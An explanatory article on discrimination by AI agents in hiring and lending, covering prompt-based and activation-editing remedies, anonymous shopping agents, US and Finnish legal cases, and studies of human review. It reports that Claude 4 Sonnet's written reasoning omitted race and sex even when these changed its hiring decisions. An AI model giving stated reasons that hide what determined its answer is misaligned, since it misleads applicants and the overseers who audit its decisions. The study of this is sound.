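Averaging over names resembles Pope and Sydnor's prediction step but lacks the fitting step before it. In their method, the regression first separates the neighborhood from the group, which lowers the weight on the neighborhood to 2. A language model that sees a name next to an address may not make that separation, and Wu and Xiao's results give little reason to expect it to. If the model gives the address a weight of 4.4 whichever name appears, averaging over names leaves that weight at 4.4.

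The operator could swap the college and the address as well, but averaging over those swaps would remove any information they carry about the applicant. Some combinations would also look odd, and the model might treat a résumé with a man's name and a women's college as an error or a test. Using four names also requires four times as many model calls, which matters little for a short list of candidates but more for a million applications.

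### Telling the model to ignore race

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested four such instructions, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a detailed set of fairness principles. They used real information technology résumés with names that suggested a race and sex.

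The instructions worked with simple prompts, where gaps in interview rates were close to zero, as earlier studies had also found. The researchers then kept the same four instructions but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text about Meta, the gap in favor of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B, an open model, and to between 6 and 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

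The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to reason before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, Karvonen and Marks replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older Claude model because the newer one rejected almost everybody. They suspected that phrases about diversity in Meta's text caused the gap, but it was about as large after they removed those phrases.

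An operator who read the models' reasoning would not have noticed the bias. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The researchers examined its reasoning for the 63 résumés on which its decision changed with the candidate's group, and found no mention of race or sex.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may follow such instructions more consistently. The result still shows why an operator has to test an instruction inside the agent's complete prompt, since all four instructions would have passed a test with a short prompt. Assuming that the bias runs in the expected direction and correcting for it would also be a mistake, because an instruction to give minority candidates extra consideration would have widened these gaps.

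### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to change how the models process a file. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers at every layer of the network. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, so texts about one group tend to lie further along the direction than texts about another.

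The researchers found directions for race and sex with a set of artificial decision scenarios. For race, they averaged the numbers for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and took the difference. Each time the model later read a résumé, they measured how far its numbers lay along that direction and moved them to the midpoint between the two averages. If texts about white people average 3 on this scale and texts about Black people average 1, the edit sets every text to 2. In symbols, with u for the direction (scaled to length 1), b for the midpoint and v for the model's numbers:

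new v = v − (v·u − b) × u

They applied this at every layer and to every piece of text, which is the closest equivalent in a language model to holding the group label at its average.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 percentage point in most tests and less than 2.5 points in all of them, including the prompts with realistic company material and the demand for the top 10%. It also worked in the alumni-network experiment, where only a college suggested race. A plausible explanation is that the model first infers race from the college and then uses it, and the edit interrupts the second step. Whatever else the model associates with the college, apart from race, should survive the edit, much as x keeps its weight of 2.

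The models lost some general ability. The table gives their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

MMLU does not measure whether a model picks good candidates. In settings where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the share of candidates they accepted by at most 1.8 percentage points, but they may have accepted different candidates. An employer would want to know whether the edited model still ranks stronger applicants higher, and testing that requires résumés with a known correct order.

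An operator also needs access to the model's internals, which is possible with open models like these four. An employer who rents a commercial model has to rely on the developer. The study covered only Black and white candidates and men and women, and other groups would need their own directions. The prompts usually contained no detailed job description. Karvonen and Marks mention an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) that removed only about half the bias and carried over poorly between prompt formats, so success may depend on the method.

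An employer who cannot edit the AI model can use it just to extract facts about applicants, then score those facts with a separate fitted model. Because the fitted model has coefficients, the employer can apply Pope and Sydnor's remedy to it.

### When the buyer hides behind an agent

So far the decision-maker's side has done the hiding, but an AI agent could also do it for the person being judged. In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a shopping agent that opens its own account, pays with a single-use card and has the goods sent to a parcel locker. The seller never learns who the customer is. They argue that such agents remove everything algorithmic discrimination depends on, including purchase history, location and demographic proxies, so a seller "can do no better than to treat every anonymous counterparty alike."

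This is a legal argument, not an experiment, and Mukherjee and Chang attach an important condition to it. A device's technical fingerprint, payment data, a delivery address or a link between two sessions could each reveal something about the customer. For instance, a seller who knows that 80% of the people near a customer's parcel locker belong to a particular group has much the same information as the lender who knew the neighborhood.

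Some of the remaining information about the buyer is harder to hide because the agent has to tell the seller what the buyer wants. An order for halal food or a textbook on pregnancy suggests something about the buyer even if it comes from a new account. The choice of agent may also reveal something if some people can afford only a cheap one whose behavior sellers can recognize.

Whether someone uses an agent can itself become a proxy for their group. Mukherjee and Chang expect wealthier and more technically skilled people to adopt agents first, and they warn that discrimination would then concentrate on people without one. Suppose two groups of shoppers, A and B, are equal in size, and 40% of A and 10% of B use agents. Group B then makes up 20% of the customers with agents and 60% of those without. If a store charges customers without an agent $2 more, shoppers from B pay an average of $1.80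 extra and shoppers from A pay $1.20. The store can do this without knowing any customer's group, because it only needs to know who uses an agent. Mukherjee and Chang propose free or subsidized agents, which would reduce this gap if people in both groups took them up.

Sellers may also refuse to deal with agents. Mukherjee and Chang think current US law would generally allow this, and that sellers have reason to do it, since they earn money from customer profiles. Mukherjee and Chang compare such a ban to past laws that forced people to identify themselves.

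They also worry that anonymity would make discrimination impossible to prove, because a store with no data on its customers' groups has nothing to compare. Statistics on the store's real customers would indeed not reveal it, but if a cue such as the locker's location still affects prices, an auditor can send out agents that differ only in that cue and compare what they pay. If nothing the seller sees is related to the customer's group, prices cannot depend on the group, so there would be no such discrimination to find.

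The claim is strongest for purchases such as a book, where the seller only needs to be paid. A hospital has to examine the patient, and an employer has to know what an applicant can do. A lender has to know how likely the borrower is to repay, so hiding the borrower's identity usually means hiding the credit history too. Suppose half of all borrowers have a 2% risk of default and the other half have a 10% risk. If everyone applied through an anonymous agent, the lender would charge for a risk of 6%. The safer borrowers would do better to show their records and pay for a risk of 2%. Staying anonymous would then count against a borrower, as with the voluntary drug test, and the lender would charge anyone who did so for a risk of 10%.

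## What liability, disclosure and human review can correct

Applicants who must show a lender their records depend on rules about how the lender uses them. Lawmakers can write such rules for the inputs to a decision, the results for each group, the reasons the lender gives, and the process for checking its decisions.

| Rule | Part of the decision | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
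| Ban on disparate treatment | Inputs and motives | Direct use of race or sex, even when the group average is accurate | Proxies that nobody chose because of race |
| Disparate-impact liability | Results | Gaps that come from proxies, noisy records or false beliefs | Which of these produced the gap |
| Duty to give reasons | Reasons | Factual errors, and fields an applicant can challenge | Influences that the stated reasons leave out |
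| Audits and human review | Process | Missing tests, and mistakes visible in a single file | Small biases spread over thousands of files |

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means a neutral rule harms one group more than others without sufficient justification.

### Inputs and motives

A loan officer who charges an applicant more because she is Black commits disparate treatment, even if the officer is right about the average default rate for Black borrowers. If the officer uses her neighborhood instead, the applicant would normally have to prove that the officer chose it because of race.

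Discriminatory intent is hard to prove when a language model makes the decision. Usually nobody told the agent to use an applicant's address, and there is no memo explaining why it did. A correspondence audit can show that the address changes the decision, but not why. A ban on intentional discrimination therefore works best against an operator who puts race in the prompt or tells the agent to favor a group.

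### Comparing selection rates

In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. The table applies this rule to employers from earlier examples, with s = 10 and, except for the perfect test, n = 10.

| Employer | Skill required | Share of A who pass | Share of B who pass | Ratio |
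|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a perfect test; true averages are 50 and 44 | 55 | 31% | 14% | 0.44 |
| Wrongly thinks B averages 44; both average 50 | 55 | 24% | 13% | 0.54 |
| Has the same false belief | 40 | 92% | 84% | 0.91 |

The first employer fails the comparison even though it judges every applicant correctly. The employer with the false belief fails when it hires selectively, but passes when it hires leniently, even though its belief is just as wrong. So the ratio can't show whether an employer is justified in relying on a proxy.

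Adding up results from different jobs can also hide a gap. Suppose a company hires 60% of 100 applicants from group A and 45% of 400 from group B for its warehouse. For its office, it hires 20% of 400 from A and 14% of 100 from B. B's hiring rate is less than four-fifths of A's in both jobs, but across the whole company it is 39%, compared with 28% for A. According to *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), a Stanford study found a similar problem in practice: hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

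The ratio is only the start of a disparate-impact case. In employment, applicants must identify a practice that causes the gap. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have done less harm. Evidence about whether a proxy's weight is justified, such as Wu and Xiao's comparison with a fitted regression, bears on the employer's defense. Pope and Sydnor's method might qualify as the alternative, if a court accepted its use of group data.

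### A college's default rate

Until September 13, 2017, the US student-loan company Earnest used the default rate of an applicant's college in its refinancing decisions. The US Department of Education publishes this figure, called the cohort default rate. It contributed a subscore to Earnest's scoring model, and applicants with higher total scores got better interest rates.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a 2025 settlement with Earnest, alleges that the subscore was more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones. Earnest denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $2.5 million.

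The college's default rate works like the group average in Phelps's formula, and it may be an average for the wrong group. Suppose a college had 1,000 borrowers, of whom 400 dropped out and 600 graduated, and that 25% of the dropouts and 5% of the graduates defaulted. The college's rate is 13%, but a graduate who applies to refinance belongs to a group whose rate is 5%.

The attorney general alleged, among other things, that people at Earnest chose the model's fields and weights without a firm procedure for checking whether they predicted anything, and that the company never tested its models for disparate impact. The attorney general did not allege that the rate failed to predict default. Earnest agreed not to use the rate or a college's rank in any model, so nobody had to work out how much weight the rate deserved.

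Other terms of the settlement would let Earnest answer that question for other fields. It has to test its models every year and keep each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction, the price it offered and the borrower's repayment history. It can then compare a field's weight with what the field predicts, but only for people it lent to.

The settlement also covers a rule that could be found without statistics. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected applicants who didn't have at least a green card, before considering their ability to repay.

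### A score made only of group averages

In July 2015, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no record of missed payments, and the lender had not asked about his income. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* explains that the scoring system gave him points according to how common bad credit records were in the groups he belonged to. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language.

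In Phelps's terms, the lender gave the applicant's own record no weight and based its estimate entirely on group averages. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice on March 21, 2018, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000. Svea Ekonomi said it would appeal but never did.

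The lender had defended its method on economic grounds, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. But lenders may never use gender in a credit decision, according to a summary of the ruling by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA (2020), so that defense could not succeed for gender however accurate the averages were. The tribunal found the use of native language particularly objectionable, and thought the use of age might be acceptable mainly for young applicants.

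It also held that a person's ability to repay cannot be inferred from where they live, even statistically. That is too strong as a claim about data, because location can carry some information. However, census-tract data added almost nothing to the best model of credit card default in Mexico.

Finnish lenders may still use statistics to complement information about a person's own finances. If an applicant's file is empty, the practical remedy is therefore to ask about income, which also follows from the formula. The ruling protects an applicant less if their file contains noisy individual records, because a lender can point to those records and still give the group average most of the weight.

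FIN-FSA (2026) reviewed lenders eight years after the ruling and found that some had not checked whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law.

### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its hiring software and got none. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that his résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so reproduces past bias. Workday disputes this.

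Workday sells software and does not employ the people it screens, so the court first had to decide whether Workday could be liable. In 2024, the court held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if employers have given it tasks they traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the disparate-impact claims continue.

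In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed a further claim that Workday's software screens out people with disabilities through proxies such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday answers that its technology considers only job qualifications and not protected traits. That would help against a claim of disparate treatment but doesn't answer one of disparate impact, since an employment gap or the college someone attended can still be linked to a protected group.

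The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025, the court let applicants over 40 join a collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard Mobley had to meet for this step a "low bar." More than 15,000 people have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse class status for the race, sex, age and disability claims. The hearing is on March 9, 2027. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

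Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. The company says the three features at issue came from two companies, used different training data and worked as each customer configured them. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched a feature on and from nearly 500 that had not.

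This last argument shows how little we can learn from individual rejections. Employers made about one offer for every 13 applications through Workday in 2024, so most applications fail with or without AI. Only a comparison of rates by group, with the features on and off, could show whether the features made things worse for older applicants. A rule about results is therefore hard to enforce if nobody records the protected attribute. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert could not make the comparison for age because the data the company had to hand over contain no ages.

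### The law at the end of 2026

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directs federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. It does not repeal the laws themselves. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so applicants can still bring such claims in court, as Mobley has.

In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has gone further. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in credit, and the bureau implements it through Regulation B. Since 1977, the regulation had indicated that Congress intended lenders to be liable for the effects of neutral practices, known as disparate impact. The new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on July 21, 2026, and states that the act does not allow disparate-impact claims. It keeps the ban on disparate treatment,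 as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* notes. Even before the rule took effect, the bureau had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and focused on direct evidence of intent, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Courts may disagree with the bureau's reading, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. Lenders can also be liable under state law. Massachusetts accused Earnest of violating both the federal credit act and the state's own consumer-protection law, which the bureau's rule does not change.

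Some states have added rules for AI in hiring. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, describes three:

- Illinois has prohibited employers since January 1, 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.
- Connecticut has not let employers use the involvement of an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination claim since October 1, 2026. The state's human rights commission may take evidence of anti-bias testing into account, but testing does not guarantee protection. From October 1, 2027, employers will also have to disclose such things as a tool's purpose and the kinds of data it uses.
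- New York City has required an independent bias audit every year, and notice to candidates, since July 2023.

The New York audits compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, so they would not detect the age discrimination that Mobley alleges. In December 2025, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and found that the city had misrouted complaints and reviewed published audits only superficially.

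The EU AI Act classes AI systems for hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage as high-risk. Companies that supply them will have to control the quality of their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

### For and against disparate-impact liability

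One objection, which the bureau makes about the credit act, is that courts and regulators have read this liability into laws that do not contain it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) adds that regulators used it to look for unintended bias without showing what had caused a gap. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* counters that Congress, the courts and regulators had accepted the effects test for 50 years. Settling this dispute over one statute's wording and history would not show whether such liability is good policy.

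The complaint about causes has some merit. The employer with a perfect test fails the four-fifths comparison without misjudging anyone, and would then have to pay lawyers and statisticians to prove that it had judged applicants correctly. According to the executive order, the threat of such cases pushes employers to balance their hiring by race. An employer that does so may hire unqualified people from one group, and in Coate and Loury's model that can discourage members of the group from training.

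The case for liability without proof of intent is that most mechanisms that produce unequal treatment in AI agents involve no intent to harm a group. A model can misread an ordered field, give a college too much weight or stop learning about a neighborhood after two bad loans. A rule against only intentional discrimination gives a lender no reason to look for these errors. It may even discourage testing, since a test that finds a gap could later serve as evidence that the lender knew about it.

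Liability does not guarantee that lenders will test for disparate impact, either. Earnest allegedly ran no such tests in years when federal regulators still recognized disparate-impact claims.

The argument for liability seems stronger for AI agents, provided that courts treat a gap in selection rates as a reason to investigate and not as proof. An operator can rerun an agent on thousands of files to find out what caused a gap, which nobody can do with a human recruiter. This makes it cheaper for employers who used a proxy properly to defend themselves, and harder for those who didn't to claim ignorance.

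### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A US lender that refuses an application has to send an adverse-action notice with the specific reasons. The bureau's new rule leaves this duty in place. The notice lets an applicant correct a wrong record or fix a problem before applying again, and it can expose a bad practice. The Finnish case began when the man asked Svea Ekonomi why it had refused him, and the company first answered that it owed him no explanation.

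According to the settlement, Earnest's notices sometimes gave the wrong reason for a denial. Employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu that, at various times, lacked some of the educational fields the model used, and when the true reason was missing, they picked another. Suppose an applicant starts with 100 points and needs 80 to qualify, but loses 18 for the college's default rate, 9 for debt and 4 for a short credit history, leaving a score of 69. If the notice gives debt as the reason, the applicant may pay it all off, reapply with a score of 78 and be denied again.

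With a scoring model like this one, a lender can find the main reason by checking which field lowered the score the most. A language model writes its reasons as text, and the text may not describe what determined the answer. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, for example, when a candidate's race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on a résumé, the model did not mention either in its reasoning.

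A lender can test a stated reason by changing the file. Suppose an agent refuses a woman with a fourteen-month credit history and gives her short history as the reason. The lender reruns the file with a ten-year history, then with the original history and an address in another neighborhood. If the agent still refuses her with the longer history but approves her with the other address, the stated reason is wrong. Each version needs several runs because answers vary by chance. Asking for a score also helps, because when two problems are each enough for a refusal, fixing one would not change a yes-or-no answer.

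This test can detect an influence only if someone thinks to vary it, which is another reason to leave the decision to a fitted model with visible weights. The Earnest settlement also supports this approach, since it requires interpretable models and a way to check every reason on every notice.

An applicant who was truthfully told "Your college's default rate is too high" would have learned what happened to them, but not that Black and Hispanic applicants were losing points for it more often. Detecting that disparity requires results for the whole group.

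### Whether human reviewers correct the agent

Many employers rely on a person to catch an AI tool's mistakes. In a 2024 survey reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. The study tested whether such reviewers correct a biased recommendation.

The University of Washington and Indiana University researchers had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations, half well-paid, such as construction manager, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. An earlier group had given similar quality ratings to the work histories used in the comparison. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships in student or ethnic associations indicated their race. Each participant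 compared white candidates with Black, Asian or Hispanic ones.

The researchers simulated the AI so they could set its bias. Every participant did one round with no recommendations, one with balanced recommendations, one with a moderate bias and one with a severe bias. One version of the moderate bias copied the preferences of real language models. When choosing between white and Black candidates, this version favored white candidates about 83% of the time. The severely biased AI recommended every candidate from one group and nobody from the other.

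People chose white and other candidates at equal rates when the AI gave no recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations were biased, people favored whichever group the AI favored, up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the bias matched common stereotypes about race and status or contradicted them, so the participants were not just using the AI to justify preferences they already had.

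Previous experience with hiring or with AI made no detectable difference. People's opinion of the recommendations did matter, but even those who thought them poor or unimportant were sometimes swayed. Taking an implicit association test first raised by 13% the chance that people chose candidates who went against the stereotype. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. This effect would help if the AI favored the stereotypical group, but it could worsen the imbalance if the AI already favored the other group.

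The task made it easy to follow the AI because the candidates were about equally qualified, so reviewers could accept a recommendation without choosing a worse candidate. They might resist more if the AI passed over someone clearly better. The even choices people made without AI may also understate human bias, since real US employers respond to Black applicants less often than to similar white ones. But a group cue is most likely to decide the outcome when candidates are similar, and reviewers corrected very little in those cases.

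A reviewer also can't detect a small bias by reading files one at a time. The post-trained models that Wang and colleagues tested chose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 53 times in 100. A reviewer would need to see roughly 2,200 such choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this rate from an even split. The four-fifths comparison wouldn't flag it either, because the men's rate of 47% is 89% of the women's 53%, which is above the 80% threshold.

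Human discretion can also add errors. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model, for example to give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. According to the settlement, Earnest later designed a model at least partly to reproduce the earlier decisions, so the underwriters' judgments could still affect applicants after the overrides ended.

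Employers could make human review more useful by having reviewers choose before they see the agent's recommendation. That takes as long as screening without AI, so a large employer might do it only for a random sample of applications. Where the reviewer and the agent disagree, a second person can read the file without knowing who made which choice. The employer can then check whether the disagreements tend to go against the same group.
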